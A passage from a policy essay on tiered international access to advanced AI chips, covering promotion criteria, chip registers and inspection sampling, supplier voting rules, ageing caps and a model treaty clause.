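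Malaysia's experience is a reason for doubt. In July 2025 it began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, in response to concerns about diversion. Sixteen months later the United States put Malaysia on the list anyway. Malaysia may have enforced the permits poorly, or American officials may have given them little weight. Without a published test, the Malaysian government can't tell which is true, or whether stricter permits would get the country off the list.

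## What should a state have to show to gain fuller access to compute?

Malaysia still can't tell what would get it off the American list. States need to know what they must show to earn better access to compute. Researchers have proposed several agreements on AI chips since 2023, but few of these proposals explain how a state could move up a tier.

### Conditions of entry and ways up

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted international AI standards and could enforce them, probably by measuring results as the FATF does. Other governments could then block chip exports to uncertified countries. A country that failed could improve and try again. But Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary for chip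 exports and not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons.

The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to a path to fuller access. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with international safeguards on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems. Belfield writes that a refusal "does not have to be permanent", since members can reassess a country that comes into compliance, though they would have no deadline for doing so. The proposal also leaves room for a middle tier of countries that could buy chips with restricted networking, which are hard to combine into large clusters.

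Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), parties could normally buy chips and outsiders normally could not, but a state could earn nothing further after joining. The treaty would prohibit everyone from training AI systems with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. The United States and China would each hold a veto on the governing council, which could add members but would have no test for choosing them. The treaty would in effect create a second, less visible tier, because a party could buy chipmaking equipment only if the council agreed unanimously, after judging the risk that the party would divert it or leave the treaty.

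Newer work is mostly about how to track chips. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each advanced chip when it leaves the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals but does not address law or sovereignty. These tracking methods could supply the evidence for a promotion test, but a regime would still have to decide what counts as passing.

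### What a government can change

A test motivates a government only if the government can pass it. A government can enact an export-control law, hire inspectors and give them access to data centres, but it can't change its country's location near a smuggling route, or quickly make the country rich or an American ally. The 2025 American rule mixed the two kinds of criterion by considering both a country's action against diversion and its AI "ecosystem".

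Some criteria are only partly within a state's control. A state can set up a chip register, but the register will have gaps if manufacturers do not share their sales records. A poor state can pass a law and still lack the specialists to enforce it. Trager and colleagues would let such states ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them. They cite aviation as a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved the problem. Help of this kind makes a state's ability to meet the criteria depend less on its income.

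Geography affects risk because smugglers prefer busy ports. A regime could therefore inspect trading hubs more often while holding them to the same test as other states. The extra inspections would burden hubs but would not bar them from fuller access.

It also matters whether the test measures laws or results. Many countries that passed the FATF's older, mainly legal test are back on its grey list. Results are better evidence, but they take longer to appear and can be ambiguous. One compromise would be to grant a state a limited share of the additional chips once its laws are in force, and the rest after a period of good results.

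### Six candidate criteria

An assessor can quickly check whether an export-control law covers re-exports and goods in transit, but enforcement is harder to measure. A country may have seized no chips because nobody smuggles them or because officials don't look for smuggling. A better measure than seizures would be the share of a random sample of imported chips that officials can trace from the manufacturer to their present location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe this kind of tracing but rate its effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them to China. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that customs data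 from several countries can expose some of these routes. A single government would find it hard to falsify this data because its trading partners record the same shipments.

A chip register should list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip above some minimum quantity. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Assessors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and its largest customers, would be enough to start a register. The easiest way to cheat is to leave out chips that arrived illegally. An owner could also declare working chips broken and sell them, so the draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

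A state's record on inspections could be measured by how quickly inspectors get in and how much of what they find matches the register. The draft treaty requires access within 24 hours to any site its council chooses to inspect. A determined owner can still deceive inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved replacing the missing equipment with dummy servers that carried the original serial-number labels, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend testing whether equipment works and checking the labels for tampering. Another option is to tell an owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which a smuggler who no longer had them would struggle to do.

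Data-centre security matters because a thief who copies a trained AI model does not need the chips that produced it. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of protection, and a regime could require a certain level at every large site. Independent teams could test it by trying to break in. They would have to choose the sites themselves, because a government could prepare one showcase site. The standard should also be one that suppliers meet, since demanding more of an applicant than of American companies would look like an excuse to refuse. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

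A regime also needs to know whether cloud companies check their customers. Auditors could sample large accounts to see how often the company had identified the real owner and a plausible purpose. They could also pose as suspicious customers. The main loophole, as Ansari notes, is that a customer can split a large job among several providers or countries, each of which sees only a small part. A state's own providers could all pass these audits while the regime still missed the job, unless providers shared some records. They already keep records of chip-hours, power use and networking for billing.

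Domestic rules for frontier AI are the criterion most open to dispute. Belfield proposes that governments first require notice of large training runs, then add risk assessments, security standards and approval before release in later stages. An assessor could check whether the regulator had reviewed the runs that companies reported, but a government can exempt its own most sensitive projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because the rules there are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell a secret rule from no rule. A state that trains no frontier models also has little use for a full licensing system. The United States would find it awkward to insist on one, since it revoked its own federal reporting requirement for large training runs in January 2025.

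### What hardware can prove in 2026

Collecting the evidence from the chips themselves would be cheaper and less intrusive. Some of the technology is ready, but it is much better for determining where a chip is than what the chip is doing.

| Question | Available now or within about a year | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is a registered chip still there? | Inspections; location checks by response time | Location checks during shipping and storage |
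| Is there an undeclared data centre? | Satellite images of large sites | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Who is renting the chips? | Identity checks and billing records | A combined view across providers |
| What are the chips computing? | Software that recognises AI training when the operator cooperates | Tamper-resistant meters and proof of how a model was trained |
| Can regulators stop misuse? | Orders to cloud companies to cut off a customer | Secure off-switches in the chips |

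A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, could run such a system. But a circle of that radius can include several countries, so a small state would need nearby servers and faster replies.

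Finding undeclared chips is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about ten megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They also cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Most of the rest probably have ordinary owners, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

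Some chips, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, can already run programs in a protected area and produce evidence of what ran there. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this technology production-grade, but found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered these Nvidia features to customers. Extending the method to a training run across thousands of chips would take further work. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

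*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a newly emerged field and lists tamper-proof enclosures among its proposed solutions. Built-in meters that count a chip's operations are also still at the research stage. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely, so they would be in wide use by the early 2030s at best. This work would fall to chip designers, and most applicants have no say over what those designers do. A regime therefore can't fairly fail a state for lacking such meters, and for now it has to rely largely on people inspecting sites and records.

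### Checking 40,000 chips

Suppose an invented state has registered 40,000 chips and applies for a larger allocation. Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they pick some at random from the register and go to find them. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes none of the missing ones is about

(1 − p)^n.

With 1% missing and a sample of 299, that is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If inspectors find all 299, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chips are missing. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. These figures assume a very large stock, and the samples needed for a stock of 40,000 are slightly smaller:

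| Loss to rule out | Chips missing | Sample, very large stock | Sample, 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 299 | 297 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 | 2,885 |
| Just over 0.04% | 17 | 7,048 | About 6,460 |

The last row corresponds to the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. To rule out a loss just above that limit, inspectors would have to find about one chip in six. Sampling can rule out large losses with little work, but small ones require a lot.

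The 95% describes how reliable the method is, and does not mean that the state has a 95% chance of being honest. It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The register is complete.** The sample says nothing about chips that nobody registered.
- **Each chip is an independent draw.** If chips disappear in whole servers of eight, checking 38 servers covers 304 chips but gives only a 32% chance of noticing that 1% of the servers are gone.
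- **Inspectors recognise fakes.** If they miss half of them, they need 598 chips instead of 299.
- **Nobody moves chips between visits.** Otherwise one chip could stand in for another at a second site, unless inspectors check its identity or visit both sites at once.

A rule that allows no missing chips can also fail an owner for honest mistakes. If clerks had misrecorded 40 of the 40,000 chips, a sample of 299 would include at least one of those 40 about 26% of the time. Inspectors could give the owner a few days to explain a discrepancy, or they could allow one unexplained chip and increase the sample to 473, which gives the same 95% confidence of detecting a 1% loss.

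Even a perfect count would not show who uses the chips. All 40,000 could be in the right buildings while a company abroad rents them over the internet. The American threshold for licensing remote use by restricted companies is about 760 H100s, less than 2% of this state's stock if its chips are H100s. Inspectors would also have to examine the cloud companies' customer records, which are easier to falsify than a rack of working servers.

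### Would promotion work as promised?

Supplier governments may refuse to bind themselves to any test because they would lose the freedom to deny access. The United States has never published a test for its most favoured export group, which supports this concern. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before being certified. This would oblige certified suppliers to refuse uncertified countries, but not to sell to certified ones. The draft treaty goes further by presuming approval for every party, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

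A supplier might agree to presume approval for a state that passes and to give reasons if it refuses, but it is much less likely to guarantee a right to chips. Belfield points out that advanced chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so buyers have to keep coming back. A supplier that promotes the wrong state can therefore limit the damage by withholding the next generation of chips. The supplier also has a reason to presume approval, because it would gain access to registers and data centres that it could not otherwise inspect.

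Technical criteria could also disguise political choices. A supplier could set the security standard just above what an unwelcome applicant can reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a related argument that restricting openly downloadable AI models deepens poorer countries' dependence on foreign providers. It cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips used for AI. Many of the states that would have to meet the criteria therefore start with very little compute.

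Published criteria can make the politics of access easier to see, though they can't remove it, since somebody has to choose the thresholds. If a supplier wants to require an alliance or exclude a rival, the regime could make it state that as a separate condition. A state refused despite meeting all six criteria would then know that better customs checks would not change the decision.

The most serious objection to promotion is that it spreads the capability the regime exists to limit. This would be decisive if promoted states were free to build dangerous systems, for the same reason that the nuclear treaty could not let states earn the right to a bomb. But chips also run hospital software and translation services. If the regime is meant to prevent diversion, a state that keeps track of its chips can have more of them without undermining that purpose. A regime meant to stop anyone from training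 dangerous models has to limit training in every tier, as the draft treaty would.

Chips with restricted networking might one day separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, but Ansari considers chip-level limits speculative. New methods that spread training over ordinary internet connections are also making these limits less useful. For now, fuller access would have to mean more chips under continued monitoring.

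The amount would need regular review too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, two years from now 40,000 chips could do what would take 360,000 of the same chips today.

Refusing to promote a state also carries risks. Gomes argues that users who can't get AI legally turn to smugglers or to providers with less oversight, and cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Some of those buyers would have broken the rules anyway, but a state with no legal way to get more chips has less reason to stop smugglers.

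## Who should decide on placement, how often, and what if nobody acts?

A published test is of limited use to a state unless someone has to apply it by a set date and act on the result. Otherwise, a state could meet all six criteria and still wait for years, as candidates for EU membership have. A compute regime therefore needs an assessor, a voting rule, a timetable and a default rule for missed deadlines.

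### Four possible assessors

A supplier government would probably know the most about smuggling, and it could act within days. But it would have the same conflict of interest that the State Department has when it grades countries on trafficking.

If a club of supplier countries decided placement, any one government's interests would have less influence. The club could be small, because the companies at the critical steps of chip production are, according to Belfield, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Its members might still profit from keeping an applicant out. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, predicted that Australia would win data-centre business that the 2025 rule would have displaced from Malaysia. Australia would then have had a commercial reason to oppose Malaysia's promotion.

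An expert secretariat would have less at stake. In Belfield's proposal, an international agency would set standards and audit states, and the exporting countries would act on its findings. Such a body takes time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s. Rival powers also may not fully trust an expert body. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a technical body to coordinate verification but also supports separate checks by the United States and China.

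Under peer review, officials from other states assess a country, as in the FATF's evaluations. This would give lower-tier states a part in running the regime. But reviewers may go easy on a country that will soon review theirs, and few governments have officials who can inspect a large data centre.

A regime could combine these options. The secretariat could lead inspections, include officials from lower-tier states in its teams and publish its findings, while the suppliers keep the final decision. If the suppliers refused a state that had passed inspection, everyone could see that they had gone against the findings.

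### How many suppliers must agree?

Suppose the club has 38 members, as many as the most favoured American export group. If each has an independent 98% chance of agreeing to a promotion, the chance that all agree is 0.98^38, or 46%. The table compares unanimity with three other rules, assuming that every member either supports or opposes the promotion and rounding two-thirds of the club up to 26 members.

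| Rule | Chance of promotion if each member is 98% likely to support it | If 80% likely | If 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | 46% | 0.02% | Almost zero |
| Two-thirds must agree | Over 99.9% | 97% | 1.7% |
| Promotion unless two-thirds object | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| Promotion unless all object | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Governments don't decide independently, because they read the same assessment, consult their allies and trade favours. If each member still has a 98% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity could be anywhere from 24%, if no two members ever object to the same applicant, to 98%, if every objection is shared by all members.

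Assuming independence also overstates the value of trying again. If every attempt had an independent 46% chance, a state that tried five times would succeed at least once 96% of the time. In practice the same member can object each time. Peter Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, gives an example in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025). In April 2025, Colombia proposed on behalf of 130 members that the WTO start appointing new appeal judges. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had blocked the 85 before it.

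A veto also lets members pursue unrelated grievances. In 2024, 126 WTO members, including 90 developing countries, asked to add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules. The agreement would have bound only the countries that joined it. India blocked it, partly because it wanted the WTO to deal with older issues first. South Africa and Turkey later joined the objection.

Van den Bossche still sees good reasons for consensus, which gives small members an equal voice and makes compliance more likely. In a club of suppliers, however, consensus would protect the suppliers, because the applicants have no vote. Appeals for restraint are unlikely to be enough. Singapore and eight other WTO members proposed "responsible consensus" in 2024, and the United States supported the idea but kept blocking the appointment of the judges.

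Qualified majority voting would work better as a fallback if members had a deadline for reaching consensus, after which the decision went to a vote. WTO members may already vote when they cannot reach consensus, but for most decisions the rules set no such deadline, and members almost never vote.

### Promotion unless suppliers object

Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, a single objection could block a ruling in a trade dispute. WTO members now adopt a ruling automatically unless they all agree to reject it, so a country that wants to block one has to persuade even its adversary, as the WTO explains. According to a WTO brochure, this "reverse consensus" is meant to keep the parties' political weight from affecting the outcome.

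In a compute regime, a finding that a state had passed would take effect unless every supplier objected, so one friendly supplier could secure a promotion that all the others considered dangerous. A milder version would let two-thirds of the suppliers block the promotion. The EU has used this kind of rule since 2011 for some penalties on governments that break its budget rules.

Governments can also disable an automatic rule indirectly. According to METI, reverse consensus covers only certain decisions, such as setting up panels and adopting their reports, while most others need ordinary consensus. The United States was therefore able to stop appeals by refusing to appoint judges. It also kept Venezuela from getting a panel by blocking the agenda of the meeting that would have set it up. A compute regime would have to protect the secretariat's appointments, budget and agenda from the same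 tactic.

Security suppliers would probably resist even the milder version. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO panels should only note a government's claim of essential security, not review it. A government that rejects outside review of its trade restrictions is unlikely to accept a rule that commits it to exporting advanced chips if other countries stay silent.

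No voting rule could easily overcome an American refusal. Four of the five largest AI chip designers are American, and the fifth, China's Huawei, accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A more realistic rule would promote the state automatically but let a supplier withhold its own chips if it publicly cited security and regularly renewed the claim. The United States could still make a promotion almost worthless this way, but it would have to keep repeating its objection in public.

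### Limits that age

The American allocations of 2025 were fixed in total performance for three years, while the chips kept improving. CSIS used an estimate that performance per chip doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a cap worth 50,000 chips today covers about 16,700 new ones after three years:

50,000 × 2^(−3/1.9) ≈ 16,700.

Newer data suggest that the cap ages somewhat faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. At that rate, performance doubles roughly every 18 months, and the cap covers only 12,200 new chips after three years. At a slower Epoch AI estimate of 36% a year, it would cover about 20,000. That slower estimate leaves out extra gains from shorter number formats and circuits specialised for AI, so it probably understates how fast a cap on AI chips ages.

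The state loses less than the drop in its chip count suggests, because it can do as much computing as before with fewer machines and less electricity. But its position relative to other countries weakens, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The next table compares three kinds of cap after three years. Each cap starts at 50,000 chips, and the world stock starts at 15 million, close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Each year, chips improve by a factor of 1.6 and the world stock grows by a factor of 2.5, the recent growth rate of Epoch AI's figures for new capacity.

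| Type of cap | New chips it covers | Total performance, in today's chips | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total performance | 12,200 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Indexed to performance per chip | 50,000 | 205,000 | 0.09% |
| Fixed share of world stock | 191,000 | 781,000 | 0.33% |

Even the indexed cap shrinks by about three-quarters as a share of the world's stock, because other countries buy more chips as well as better ones. A cap set as a share of that stock avoids this, but it lets the state's computing power grow almost 16-fold whether or not the increase is safe.

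A share cap also needs an agreed world total. Customs records now make national estimates possible, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. But its estimate of the chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so governments could dispute the total. Shares are easier to apply to a company, which knows how many chips it owns. The 2025 rule, for example, would have required American companies with universal approval to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

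The best cap depends on what the regime is for. An indexed cap suits a regime meant to prevent diversion, because the number of new chips that inspectors have to track stays roughly constant. If the aim is to limit dangerous capabilities, even a fixed cap may be too loose, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Measures of raw performance also exclude some hardware improvements. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also reflects memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

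At the current pace, a fixed cap covers 37% fewer new chips after one year and 61% fewer after two. This supports CSIS's recommendation to revise thresholds every year. A state's enforcement record changes more slowly, and yearly inspections everywhere would overwhelm a new secretariat. A regime could therefore update its thresholds by formula every year and review placements every two years.

### Taking access away

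A state facing demotion needs notice, written reasons and a chance to appeal to people who did not make the original assessment. But a long notice period would let a dishonest buyer stock up, so the regime should freeze extra deliveries during that period.

In an emergency, a supplier should be able to stop deliveries before anyone has heard the state's side. The suspension should end after a short, fixed period unless the secretariat confirms the evidence. Otherwise a supplier could keep a state out indefinitely without proving its case.

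Chips that have already arrived are a harder problem. Many belong to private companies, and a government that has just lost its status has little reason to help collect them. The chips do become outdated, but Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A state demoted soon after a delivery could therefore stay near the frontier for several years and run ordinary services on the chips for longer.

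Suppliers could shorten this period by withholding repairs, spare parts and software updates, though this would also hurt hospitals and other ordinary users. Belfield describes a stronger method, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate. Secure versions of this method do not exist yet. Buyers might also value promotion less if a foreign government could switch off their data centres.

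Staged access reduces the number of chips at risk. If a promoted state receives its extra chips in four deliveries, a supplier that discovers smuggling after the second can stop the other two. But staging does not deter a government that behaves well until the last delivery. It can also be expensive. Data-centre owners often borrow heavily, and CSIS warns that even short delays can leave them with loan payments and no revenue. The regime should therefore set delivery dates in advance and keep to them unless the secretariat finds a breach.

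### What should expire?

An end date can apply to a state's placement, to a numerical threshold or to the whole hierarchy, and each needs its own default rule.

If a review of a placement is late, promoting the state automatically would reward governments that obstruct inspectors, while keeping it in its current tier would reward suppliers that underfund the secretariat. A compromise is to give the state part of the benefit of promotion if it did not cause the delay.

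For thresholds, the simplest default is a formula that applies if members don't agree on a new number. Anyone who wants a stricter limit then has to argue for it.

Ending the hierarchy is riskier, even for the states at the bottom. If the tiers expired and nothing replaced them, suppliers could return to national export controls, which might be harsher. The regime should therefore state in advance what access states would have after the tiers expire. Suppliers that want to renew the tiers should have to show that diversion is still happening and that the tiers reduce it. A prediction that diversion might return should not be enough, because reviews of anti-dumping duties use that kind of test and rarely end the duties.

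A renewal vote could require majorities of both suppliers and lower-tier states, much as the ozone treaty does for changes to its timetables. Suppliers may refuse to give lower-tier states that much power, but without it those states would have no way to end the hierarchy.

### A model clause

The following clause combines these choices. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Lower-tier states may hold the equivalent of 50,000 of the newest chips, and upper-tier states 150,000. The secretariat recalculates the value of older chips every January. If it misses the date, last year's rate of change applies again.
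2. The secretariat reviews each state every two years against published criteria. It does so sooner if it has evidence of a breach, or if the state asks and has not had a review for a year.
3. A state that passes moves up after 60 days unless two-thirds of the suppliers object in writing.
4. A promoted state may buy its extra 100,000 chips in four equal parts, six months apart. Each purchase goes ahead unless the secretariat has found a breach.
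5. If a review is late and the state did not cause the delay, the state may buy one of the four parts while it waits.
6. A state that fails receives written reasons and has 90 days to appeal to an independent panel. It may not buy extra chips during that time.
7. Any supplier may halt deliveries at once if it has evidence of large-scale diversion. The halt ends after 60 days unless the secretariat confirms the evidence.
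8. A supplier may withhold its own chips for security reasons if it says so publicly and renews the claim every six months. The state keeps its tier.
9. The tiers end after eight years unless majorities of both suppliers and lower-tier states renew them. If the tiers end, every state that passed its last review gets the upper limit, and inspections continue.

### One state, two reviews

At the first review of the invented state with 40,000 registered chips, inspectors pick 473 chips at random and find 472. Their rule allows one unexplained loss, and the state meets the other criteria, so it passes. Nine of the 38 suppliers object, one of them because of a dispute over fishing. Blocking the promotion would take 26 objections, so the state moves up after 60 days. If promotion had required unanimity, the objection over fishing would have been enough to block it.

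The state buys 25,000 chips immediately, 25,000 after six months and 25,000 after a year, which brings its total to 115,000. Two months later, a supplier finds some of the state's servers on sale abroad and halts deliveries. The secretariat confirms the evidence and brings the second review forward. Inspectors again sample 473 chips, and this time nine are missing. This suggests a loss of about 2,200 chips, although the true number could plausibly be between 1,000 and 4,200.

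The state appeals and proves that three of the nine were at a repair shop. The panel accepts this, but six losses are still far more than the one the rule allows. The state returns to the lower tier with about 113,000 chips, more than twice the limit there. Because delivery was staged, the state never received the last 25,000 chips, but nobody can easily take back the rest.

The state cannot buy more chips until its stock is worth less than 50,000 new ones. If chips keep improving by 1.6 times a year, that will happen within about 21 months. The state can ask for another review after a year, and it knows from the written reasons which warehouse lost the servers.
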